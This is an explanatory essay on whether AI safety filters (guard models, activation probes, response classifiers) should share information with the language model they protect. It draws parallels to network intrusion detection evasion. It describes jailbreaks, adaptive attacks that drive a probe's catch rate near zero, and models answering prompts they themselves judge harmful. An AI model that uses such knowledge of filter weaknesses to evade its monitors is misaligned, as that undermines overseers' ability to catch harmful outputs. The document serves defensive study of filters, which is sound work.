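# Whether safety filters should understand the model they protect

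## What a safety filter can know about the model behind it

A safety filter is a check, separate from an AI model's own training, that can block a request to the model or an answer from it. The model it guards is called the protected model. Companies that offer language models to the public run such filters to stop people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms. Training already teaches the protected model to refuse many harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models on harmful requests worded to sound acceptable and harmless requests worded to sound alarming. The median model refused about one in three of the harmful requests and about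 one in twenty of the harmless ones.

Filters differ in how much information they use from the model they protect. Some read only the user's text and would work the same way with any model. Others also read the model's answer, or the numbers the model computes while producing it. This extra information may help a filter, but it can also make the filter depend on that model and perhaps inherit its mistakes.

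### Inside the protected model

The text given to a language model is called the prompt. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates each token's list using information from earlier tokens. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a long answer takes hundreds of rounds. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, only activations at or after the request's last token can reflect the whole request.

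An activation probe is a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Developers collect prompts labeled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, save the activations from a middle layer, and fit a classifier that turns those activations into a single score. In use, the system steps in when the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

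Some research filters use the model's gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, would change if one number in the model changed slightly. These filters compare the gradients that a new prompt produces with those of known harmful prompts. This takes an extra calculation, because answering a user requires no gradients.

### Three kinds of filter

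*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts filters by whether they act before the model starts, while it is computing, or after it has produced an answer. The argument here depends instead on what information a filter has about the model, which is related to when the filter acts but not fully determined by it.

An input-only filter judges the prompt without any information from the protected model. Most of these filters are guard models, which are separate language models trained or prompted to classify text as safe or unsafe. Input-only filters can stop a request before the protected model uses any compute to answer it, and they work even when the operator can reach that model only over the internet. Their drawback, as *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes, is that they have only the input to go on.

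A response-based filter uses the protected model's answer. One common form, the exchange classifier, judges the answer together with its prompt, and can do so while the answer is still streaming. The filter can also use predictions of that answer. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) have small language models draft several answers, then give the prompt and drafts to a guard model before the large model runs.

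An internal filter reads the protected model's activations or gradients. In practice, only the company that runs the model has the access this requires, unless the weights are public, in which case anyone does.

Mishra and colleagues made a harmless writing request sound violent by having the user ask for four synonyms for "happy" to "murder in my essay's opening paragraph". Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that can check prompts or answers, received only the prompt here, as an input-only filter would, and let it through. A cruder filter that searched for violent words would have blocked it.

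One protected model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, then answered the request with a list of synonyms, which a response-based filter would have had no reason to block. Another, Google's Gemma-3-12B, refused, citing the word "murder". A response-based filter would have found nothing harmful in the refusal either, and the user would still have gone without help.

To read the models' activations, Mishra and colleagues used Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. They applied it at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins. With Llama-3-8B, it raised an alarm only at the earlier position, apparently because of the word itself. With Gemma-3-12B, it raised an alarm only at the later position, where the activations already carry the model's decision to refuse, so the filter repeated the model's error.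 A probe trained on far more examples and applied at the earlier position raised no alarm for either model.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

People who say that a filter understands the model it protects may mean that it has access to the model's outputs or internals, that it can interpret whatever the model can interpret, or that it was trained for that one model. A filter can have any of these properties without the others, and arguments about filters often go wrong by treating them as one.

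A filter can use information it has access to without understanding language. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a string check that compared each answer with a fixed list of secrets and blocked any match. It let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. The check would work on any model, because a secret password is an exact string that can be listed in advance. The same method can't block weapons advice, because nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

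A larger guard model can catch more harmful requests without any access to the model it protects. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave four guard models the same 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording, with every guard set to flag 1% of harmless traffic. All four received only the prompt text. On the indirect wordings, Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 15% of the requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 120 billion parameters and reasons over a written policy, flagged 59%. The two guards had the same access but differed in more than size, so size alone may not explain the gap.

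A filter can fit a model without having access to it or comprehending it. For each of their models, Mishra and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered. The classifier had no access to the model and hardly comprehended anything. Given two harmful prompts, one that the model had refused and one that it had answered, it still scored the refused one higher 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that improvement probably comes from wording that makes any model refuse, so we shouldn't read too much into a fitted filter's success.

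An activation probe has access to the protected model's internals and is fitted to that model, but it relies on the model for almost all of its competence. It therefore needs little compute, but it can stop working when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then updated the models. Compressing the weights did little harm. After fine-tuning, which is further training for a special purpose, the probe's accuracy dropped markedly in between 43% and 54% of the tests. The information was mostly still in the model but had moved, and a low-compute realignment that needed no new labels fixed every case Duan tried to repair. A guard model that reads text needs no such maintenance when the protected model changes.

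### Error rates when harm is rare

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Moving the filter's threshold lowers one and raises the other. Attack success rate, the share of attacks that end with a harmful answer reaching the user, measures the whole system. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack succeeds only if both the filter and the model's own training fail. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the attack success rate only if the filter and the model fail independently.

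Low error rates can still produce mostly wrong alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. Only about 9% of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

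where p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate. Raising d to a perfect 100% barely moves the result. Cutting f tenfold lifts it to 49%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same sum for attacks on computer systems and concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, set the limit on such a detector.

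The assumed value of p matters just as much. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that watch for misbehaving models, scores the monitors as if 8% of cases were bad. At that rate, almost 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the rate of harm it assumes.

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. The table extends the example to the second stage, using invented but plausible figures.

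| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges blocked, of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Second stage confirms 95% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Second stage confirms 95% of the true alarms and clears half of the false ones | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Looser first stage passes on 99 harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless; second stage confirms 95% of the harmful and clears 99.9% of the rest | 94 | 50 | 65% |

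The second and third rows differ only in how often the second filter repeats the first one's false alarms. If the same harmless exchanges tend to trigger both filters, most of the benefit disappears. The last row shows why operators can tolerate a first stage that raises many false alarms. Its flags only send exchanges to the second stage and don't block them. The second stage then examines about 50,000 exchanges instead of 1,100, which is still only 5% of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds, which relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and uses a language model for scores in between.

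Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker who can reliably get past a cascade's weak first stage never faces the strong one. That would be an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted to beat a specific defence, and error rates from a fixed set of prompts don't predict how well a filter will withstand it. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated attacker full access to the model and the filter, and the catch rate of one internal filter fell to nearly zero. Full access is realistic for open models, but someone attacking a commercial service has much less.

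### Two opposing intuitions

One intuition is that a filter should interpret prompts as the protected model does, because otherwise it can miss what the model picks up. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the guard model LlamaGuard 2 classified a prompt as safe, but Llama-3-70B responded to it with advice on spreading a panic through fake news. Given only the prompts, LlamaGuard 2 caught 71.6% of those that an automated attack had tuned for Llama-3-70B. Models can also follow ciphers and rare languages that a smaller guard may not, and this gap could widen as protected models improve. On this view, the protected model's own interpretation of a prompt is the best evidence of what the prompt will do.

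However, a filter that shares the model's representations may also share its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues tried 38 ways of reading activations. With the same number of false alarms, Latent Guard, applied at the last token before the answer, caught 44% of the harmful prompts, against 32% for the models' own refusals. But every reading that clearly beat the refusals was also closely correlated with them. Such a filter mostly catches prompts the model was already inclined to refuse, and it is weakest on those the model is entirely willing to answer. There were exceptions, since the model complied outright in three or four of the twelve flagged answers that the researchers sampled.

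Karne also found that a model and a probe on its activations tended to fail on the same requests. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. The probe flagged 43% of the indirect requests, but only 21% of those the model answered. About 42% of the indirect requests got past both the probe and the model, compared with the roughly 30% expected if the two failed independently.

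Separate filters did the same thing, so that result is not a clear reason to keep the filter separate. Llama Guard 3, which shares no activations with Gemma, flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those Gemma answered. Karne attributes this to both models and guards treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Separation may also become less useful over time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, although their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, not safety filters.

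However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a text classifier worked better together than either did alone. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, errors overlapped less between the probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. Karne, by contrast, averaged the scores within each of 21 pairs of monitors, and only one pair beat the best single monitor. Both results could well be right, because Karne's monitors were tested on prompts covering many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's probe monitored the answer as the model wrote it, and only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

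## Network intrusion detection and the computers it guards

Network engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) searches network traffic for attacks. It usually runs on its own machine, receives a copy of everything that crosses an important link, and raises an alarm when the traffic matches a known attack. One NIDS can monitor traffic for hundreds of computers, called hosts. The hosts may run Windows, Linux or something else, and the NIDS normally has no access to any of them. In that respect it resembles an input-only filter, with the host in place of the protected model.

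Networks carry data in packets, and a long message travels in several pieces. Each piece carries a number that marks its place, because pieces can arrive late, twice or out of order. The host puts them back together, a step called reassembly. The network intrusion detection system (NIDS) has to do the same before it can search the message, because most such systems look for signatures, strings of bytes that known attacks contain. The Internet Protocol, in its older version IPv4 or newer version IPv6, moves packets from machine to machine. TCP turns them into a continuous stream for a program such as a web server.

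### Why a copy of the traffic is not enough

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that network traffic doesn't contain enough information to show what is happening on the machines that receive it. A packet's effect depends on what the host does with it, which a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) can only predict. A packet may pass the NIDS and then expire before it reaches the host. One operating system may accept a slightly malformed packet that another discards. A host that has run out of memory discards even valid packets. They called a question about traffic ambiguous if the NIDS can't answer it without a second source of information.

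None of the four commercial systems that Ptacek and Newsham tested reassembled split packets correctly, but more careful programming could have fixed that. As Handley, Paxson and Kreibich pointed out in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), however, careful programming can't fix the problems that arise when the NIDS lacks information about the host's software or the route to it. An attacker can often get that information by probing the host, and may then have more of it than the NIDS has.

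Ptacek and Newsham described two ways to exploit the difference. In an insertion attack, the NIDS accepts a packet that the host rejects. The extra data can break up a signature, so the NIDS finds no match even though the host receives the attack intact. In an evasion attack, the host accepts a packet that the NIDS rejects, so the NIDS misses part of the message. A stricter NIDS is less open to insertion but more open to evasion, so to avoid both, it has to be exactly as strict as each host it guards. All four commercial systems they tested were vulnerable to both attacks.

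The two machines can also accept the same packets but reassemble them differently. Suppose a four-letter word arrives in two pieces. The older piece contains letters two to four, "ATS", and the newer piece contains letters one and two, "CO". Both pieces supply the second letter. A host that keeps the older data gets "CATS", and a host that uses the newer data gets "COTS". Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, used the newer data in an overlap like this one.

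If "COTS" were the signature of an attack, a NIDS that always kept the older data would miss the attack on a 4.4BSD host. A NIDS that always kept the newer data would raise a false alarm if the same two pieces went to a Windows NT host.

A detector could raise an alarm whenever two overlapping pieces contradict each other, but Handley and colleagues objected that this would signal only a possible attack, without identifying it. They also noted that ordinary traffic contains a fair amount of strange but harmless material, including contradictory overlaps. Because attacks are so rare, most of these alarms would probably be false, as in Axelsson's calculation.

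### Rewriting the traffic

A NIDS could instead search every possible reading of the traffic. This is practical when an ambiguity has only a few possible answers for a whole connection. In some remote logins, for example, the NIDS can't determine whether the backspace key or the delete key erases a character, but the same answer holds throughout the login dialogue, so it only has to track two readings.

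The method fails when each new packet can add another ambiguity, because n independent ambiguities with two readings each produce 2ⁿ possible messages. Handley and colleagues give an example with four disputed letters, which make 16 possible words. Thirty would make more than a billion, and an attacker can send as many disputed letters as they like.

Handley and colleagues proposed removing the choice with a traffic normaliser, a device that sits between the internet and a site and rewrites packets before they reach the NIDS or the hosts. For instance, if a sender transmits the same stretch of data twice with different contents, the normaliser can overwrite the second version with the first. Every host then receives the same data twice, so it no longer matters which copy a host keeps, and nobody needs to know what software the hosts run.

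Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field to find the ambiguities. For each field, they asked which values an attacker could exploit, what a normaliser could do about them, and what legitimate uses the change would damage. They arrived at 73 rewriting rules and built 54 into a program called norm.

On a PC that cost less than $1,000, norm processed about 101,000 packets a second from a recording of a laboratory's internet traffic. The same program handled about 727,000 a second when it only copied them. The test did not include moving packets on and off the network, but Handley and colleagues judged norm fast enough for a link carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction.

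The traffic normaliser norm was slower on hostile traffic. It processed 86 megabits a second when most of the recorded packets were split into tiny pieces and shuffled slightly, and 41 when the pieces were shuffled more heavily. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi described the memory and processing needed for reassembly and normalisation as a barrier above 10 gigabits a second.

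Normalisation also has side effects. Many rules affect only invalid packets, but some change legitimate traffic. Every packet carries a limit on how many machines may pass it along, so a packet with a low limit may reach the NIDS but not the host. The normaliser can raise the limit so that the packet arrives, but this breaks traceroute, which maps a route by sending packets with deliberately low limits. Another rule breaks the method computers use to find the largest packet a route will carry. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site, and warned that people tend to underestimate the long-term value of leaving the protocols intact.

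An attacker can target the normaliser itself by flooding it with incomplete messages, which it has to hold in memory. Unlike a NIDS that only monitors traffic, the normaliser can respond by dropping connections. This keeps the ambiguous traffic out but may cut off legitimate users.

Rewriting traffic can't remove every ambiguity. TCP allows a sender to mark one byte of a message as urgent. If the sender transmits "robot" and marks the "b", the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting in that program. Both are legitimate results, so a normaliser that doesn't know the setting can't choose between them. Handley and colleagues doubted that this case mattered much in practice, but it shows why they confined their rules to the lower layers of the network, where the receiving program's interpretation of a message rarely matters.

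### Profiling each host

The alternative is to leave the traffic unchanged and find out how each host will treat it. One technique, active mapping, builds a profile of each host's policies and the network around it. The network intrusion detection system (NIDS) consults this profile when it reassembles traffic for that host. Tests on about 6,700 hosts in 2003 found wide variation in those policies. Using the profiles added very little work while the NIDS ran.

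Snort, a widely used NIDS, adopted the idea in a simpler form. In *Frag3 in CVS HEAD*, Roesch (2004) announced a reassembly module that could follow the target's policy. An administrator assigns each host's network address to an operating system's policy, and Snort resolves overlaps as that system would. Cisco's *Target-Based Defragmentation Policies*, a manual page for its security products, describes the same approach.

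Most of the burden falls on people. Handley and colleagues had already warned that a complete version would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application on the site. Even the simpler version needs someone to keep the list of hosts correct. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues point out in *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) that a large organisation may have hundreds of hosts or more, that their addresses can change, and that several operating systems can share one address. Software that identifies operating systems from their traffic could automate part of this work.

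Aubard and colleagues also tested whether the profiles were right. They started with Allen's interval algebra, a system of logic that lists the 13 ways two intervals can relate. Four of these involve no overlap, which leaves nine ways two pieces of data can overlap. In one, the pieces cover the same stretch. The other eight come from four arrangements: the pieces share only a starting point, they share only an end point, one lies inside the other, or each sticks out at one end. Each arrangement has two versions, depending on which piece arrived first. Most earlier researchers had picked their cases by hand and missed some of the nine.

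The researchers sent all nine kinds of overlap to recent versions of four operating system families, namely Windows, Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD together with OpenBSD. Each piece of data contained a recognisable pattern, and the host echoed back what it had reassembled. The reply showed whether the host had kept the older data, kept the newer data or ignored the message. The researchers then gave the same traffic to three network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). Snort and Suricata use a profile for each host, and the researchers assumed that an administrator had assigned the profiles correctly. Zeek uses one fixed policy for each protocol, whatever the host. Testing nine overlaps on four families gave 36 comparisons per protocol. The table shows how many times the NIDS and the host handled the overlap differently.

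| System | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort (profile for each host) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| Suricata (profile for each host) | 8 of 36 (22%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| Zeek (fixed policy) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 28 of 36 (78%) | 11 of 36 (31%) |

For TCP, the profiles removed all the disagreement except in one case, which involved Solaris and two pieces that covered exactly the same stretch of data. Zeek always keeps the older TCP data, as Windows does, so Windows was the only family it agreed with in every case. For IPv4, the profiles helped much less, and Suricata with its profiles did barely better than Zeek without any.

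This is partly because the profiles are old. The IPv4 profiles in Snort and Suricata come from tests that Judy Novak published in 2005, and the TCP profiles from a follow-up by Novak and Steven Sturges in 2007. When Aubard and colleagues repeated Novak's IPv4 test, Windows and Linux no longer behaved as they had in 2005, and both now ignored the overlapping pieces altogether. TCP behaviour had hardly changed, and those profiles were still accurate.

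Old profiles don't account for every error, however. FreeBSD still handled Novak's IPv4 test as it had in 2005, yet Suricata's profile for it was wrong on two of the nine overlaps. Snort's profile, based on the same published description, was right on all nine. Novak had tested the IPv4 overlaps together in one long sequence, whereas the figures in the table come from sending them one at a time. Windows and Linux treated six of the nine kinds differently depending on how they were sent. A profile can therefore be outdated, incomplete or badly programmed, and an administrator who has filled in the list of hosts correctly would see no sign of these faults.

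The percentages don't measure the risk of a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one disagreement in the right direction. Aubard and colleagues define evasion and insertion slightly differently from Ptacek and Newsham, by where the harmful data ends up. In evasion, it reaches the host but is missing from the NIDS's version. In insertion, it appears only in the NIDS's version, where it can set off false alarms or exploit a bug in the NIDS itself. By these definitions, Snort's IPv4 and IPv6 errors allowed insertion but not evasion, while Zeek's IPv6 errors allowed both against all four families.

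All three systems can also raise an alarm when overlapping pieces contradict each other, so a wrong reassembly may still be detected. Nobody seems to have systematically measured how often such contradictions occur in ordinary traffic, which makes it hard to tell how many false alarms this would cause.

The public register of software vulnerabilities has an entry for Suricata's errors with FreeBSD and its relatives. Aubard and colleagues recommended that all operating system makers adopt the same policy, so that the ambiguity would slowly disappear as people upgraded. But developers don't always follow a common rule. The IPv6 standard has banned overlapping pieces since 2017, and all four families still reassembled most kinds.

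### Reports from the host itself

An organisation could avoid the guesswork by running a detector on every host, where there is no doubt about what arrived. But it would lose the main advantage of a NIDS, that a few monitors can cover a whole site, and it would have to maintain software on every machine.

In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Network-based Intrusion Detection with Host-based Context* (2005), Dreger, Kreibich and colleagues left detection to the network intrusion detection system (NIDS) but had the host report how it had interpreted each request. The host ran Apache, a common web server, and the NIDS was Bro, later renamed Zeek. For each request, Apache sent Bro the original text, the web address as Apache had decoded it, the name of the file it served and a status code showing whether the request had succeeded.

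A NIDS would struggle to predict alone which file a server will return, because that can depend on the server's settings and how its disk is organised, and the NIDS would need a copy of both. It also can't read encrypted requests, but Apache decrypts them anyway and can pass on the contents. The success code matters too, because many of Bro's signatures raise an alarm only if the server didn't reply with an error, which prevents false alarms from failed attacks.

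The overhead was modest. Apache took about 2 milliseconds to serve a simple page, and sending a report added about 0.3 milliseconds. Reports averaged 455 bytes, and the version that Dreger and colleagues used for the speed tests required only 120 extra lines of code. The reports could reduce the total processing load, because Bro no longer had to decode web requests, which can multiply a NIDS's load by four to six.

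Bro could also decode the traffic independently and compare its result with Apache's. A mismatch might mean that someone was trying to evade the NIDS, or that one of the two programs had a bug. Dreger and colleagues ran the system for two weeks on two university web servers, the busier of which handled 20,000 to 30,000 requests a day. Most mismatches came from outsiders trying to use the server as a relay to other sites, and others came from a few harmless differences in formatting. The researchers also attacked a test server with tools built to disguise web requests, but Apache and Bro both handled these requests, so there was little evasion to detect. The trial is good evidence that Apache's reports add an acceptable amount of overhead, but weaker evidence that comparing the two readings exposes real evasion.

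The main drawback is that somebody has to adapt each application separately. Dreger and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to Microsoft's web server, which accepted more ways of encoding a request. They also expected a larger site, with more varied settings, to produce more harmless mismatches. Because their production servers reported requests after handling them, the NIDS could raise an alarm but couldn't have stopped the request.

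### Which remedies carry over to language models

Like a NIDS and its host, a safety filter and the model it protects process the same input separately, and a jailbreak can exploit the difference. LlamaGuard 2 passed a prompt that Llama-3-70B answered with advice on spreading a panic, much as a NIDS with the wrong profile can miss an attack. But the two kinds of disagreement have different causes, and some of the network remedies require an engineer to write down everything the host might do, which is not possible for a language model.

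A host's policy for one protocol fits in a table with nine entries. For each entry, the host can keep the older data, keep the newer data or ignore the message. That allows 3⁹ = 19,683 policies, but Aubard and colleagues found only a few in use. The table is a simplification, given how much the surrounding packets changed the results for Windows and Linux.

A language model has no such table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts. The model's response can depend on every token in the prompt, and it may differ between runs because the software usually picks each new token partly at random.

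A guard model may also lack ability, whereas the NIDS lacks only a fact about the host. The NIDS can work out both "CATS" and "COTS", and the missing fact would fit on one line of a settings file. A guard model that receives a request in cipher may be unable to decode it at all, even if it is told which model it protects. It would need more ability, which usually means more computing power, and cryptographic proofs suggest that a filter much weaker than its model can't close this gap completely.

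A safety filter also needs more than a correct interpretation of the prompt. Once a NIDS has the same bytes as the host, it can search them for signatures mechanically, but a filter that interprets a prompt exactly as the model does must still judge whether answering it would be harmful. The model's own refusals show that this judgement often goes wrong.

Using reports from the host is the intrusion-detection method that applies best to safety filters. A response-based filter doesn't have to predict what the protected system will do because it receives the result, as Bro did from Apache's reports. It can ignore an attempted jailbreak that the model refused, just as Bro ignored attacks that ended in an error. The filter can have an advantage over Bro if the operator holds back the answer until the filter has checked it. However, the protected model has to generate an answer first, and the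 user may have to wait.

A detector on the host corresponds to an internal filter, but it takes processing time from every host it runs on, whereas an activation probe adds very little computation. The probe also gains less from being inside the system it monitors. Software on a host can read exactly which bytes arrived, while a probe has to be trained to infer from activations how the model interpreted a prompt, and it can get this wrong.

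That training makes a probe a kind of profile too, and it can go out of date in the same way. Duan's frozen probes often lost accuracy after fine-tuning, and companies that rely on probes have to plan to retrain them for each new model. But a change of model is easier to notice than a change in one of hundreds of hosts. The company that runs the filter usually decides when the model changes and can test the probe before release, whereas Suricata's developers had no control over changes to Windows or Linux.

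Normalisation has only a partial counterpart for prompts. An operator could strip invisible characters from a prompt, or have another model paraphrase it, and give the filter and the protected model only the cleaned version. Removing invisible characters needs no understanding and does little harm. Paraphrasing is riskier because it can spoil requests that depend on exact wording, such as proofreading or fixing a program, much as a normaliser breaks traceroute. It also doesn't guarantee that the filter and the model will interpret the prompt the same way, since they could already interpret identical text differently. The paraphrasing model would have to understand the prompt too, so a cipher that defeats the filter could also defeat the paraphraser.

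Safety filters can't borrow the method of searching every possible reading, because nobody can list all the readings of a prompt. Cai and colleagues' draft answers roughly substitute for that search by sampling a few likely responses, but the sample may not include a harmful one. A common standard is also unrealistic, because no document could specify how every model must interpret every sentence.

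The remaining option is to raise an alarm at anything ambiguous. If the model can read ciphers and the filter can't, an operator who knows this could block every prompt that seems to contain one. That would stop harmful requests in any cipher the filter can recognise, but it would also block students, puzzle writers and programmers who use ciphers for ordinary reasons.

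## Separate guard models that judge the text

A guard model can be more selective than a rule that blocks every cipher, because it can judge what the user is asking for. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published guard models that anyone can download and place in front of any chatbot.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Meta built its first guard model in the usual way. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started with a written policy covering six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. They took prompts from an Anthropic dataset and used a Llama model to write helpful answers and refusals. Meta's red team, which attacks models to test them, then labelled 13,997 prompts and answers under the policy.

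Inan and colleagues used three-quarters of these examples to fine-tune Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The resulting guard receives the policy, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if "unsafe", also the category. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first token serves as a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block.

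A guard trained this way learns one organisation's definition of harm. Llama Guard scored 0.945 out of 1 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones on examples held back from its training. It scored 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that other researchers had labelled by their own rules.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard trained in a similar way on 1.19 million examples. The guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. Language models wrote many of the examples and voted on the labels. The team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

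Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some operators would block and others would allow. To find such text, the team trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applied the label where the models' classifications differed. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

Which mode scores higher depends on the test. The report measures performance with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a guard catches most harmful items and most of its flags are right. On a strictly labelled set called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 69 in strict mode and 83 in loose mode. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement about what counts as harmful.

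OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges text against a policy that the developer writes, and it reasons in writing before it reaches a verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. However, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

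### Why keep the filter separate

A guard that needs only text works even with closed models, where outsiders can't build an internal filter. A business that rents such a model can run a guard on the prompts, and also on the answers if it wants an exchange classifier. The same guard can serve several models, and it keeps working when one of them changes, unlike many of Duan's activation probes.

The operator can also update the guard without changing the model it protects. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced teen-safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can adopt these policies without training a model.

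Outsiders can also audit a separate guard more easily. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia tested 33 filters from 17 developers, none of which employed them. They had to leave out Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic runs them around its own models and doesn't offer them separately. gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning, which helps auditors, although OpenAI warned in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that this reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy.

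The remaining argument is that a separate guard need not fail when the model fails. Karne's results count against this, since guards and models tended to miss the same requests. But a model that answers a harmful request may still be able to recognise it as harmful. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) gave a set of harmful prompts, including many jailbreaks, to Llama Guard and to Mistral-7B, a general chat model. They told Mistral only to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 56% of the prompts and Mistral 84%.

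When Mistral received the prompts as ordinary requests, about half of its answers were unsafe. So it must have given unsafe answers to at least a third of the prompts even though it could classify those prompts as harmful. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain why Llama Guard did worse. The test of false alarms was easy, however, because the harmless prompts were exam questions. Each model wrongly flagged no more than 2% of them, but Mistral might have flagged far more if the harmless prompts had been worded like jailbreaks.

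Stronger models showed the same inconsistency. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it classified as harmful when asked to judge them, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Some of the benefit of a separate filter may therefore come from asking whether a prompt is harmful. Even a second copy of the protected model, used only as a judge, could catch requests that the first copy would answer.

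### What independent tests found

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general ability matters more than specialised training. They asked general models whether a prompt was harmful and compared the results with those of filters sold or published for that purpose. On direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all six general models caught every prompt. Llama Guard 4, a newer version with 12 billion parameters, caught 70%. LLM Guard, an open-source filter that recognised some known jailbreaks, caught none.

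A year later, with newer guards, that advantage had disappeared for direct requests. Waibl and colleagues used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones, and ran the test five times. The table shows some of their results. Qwen3Guard was in strict mode, and the times and costs are for prompts sent one at a time.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
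|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | $0.08 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |

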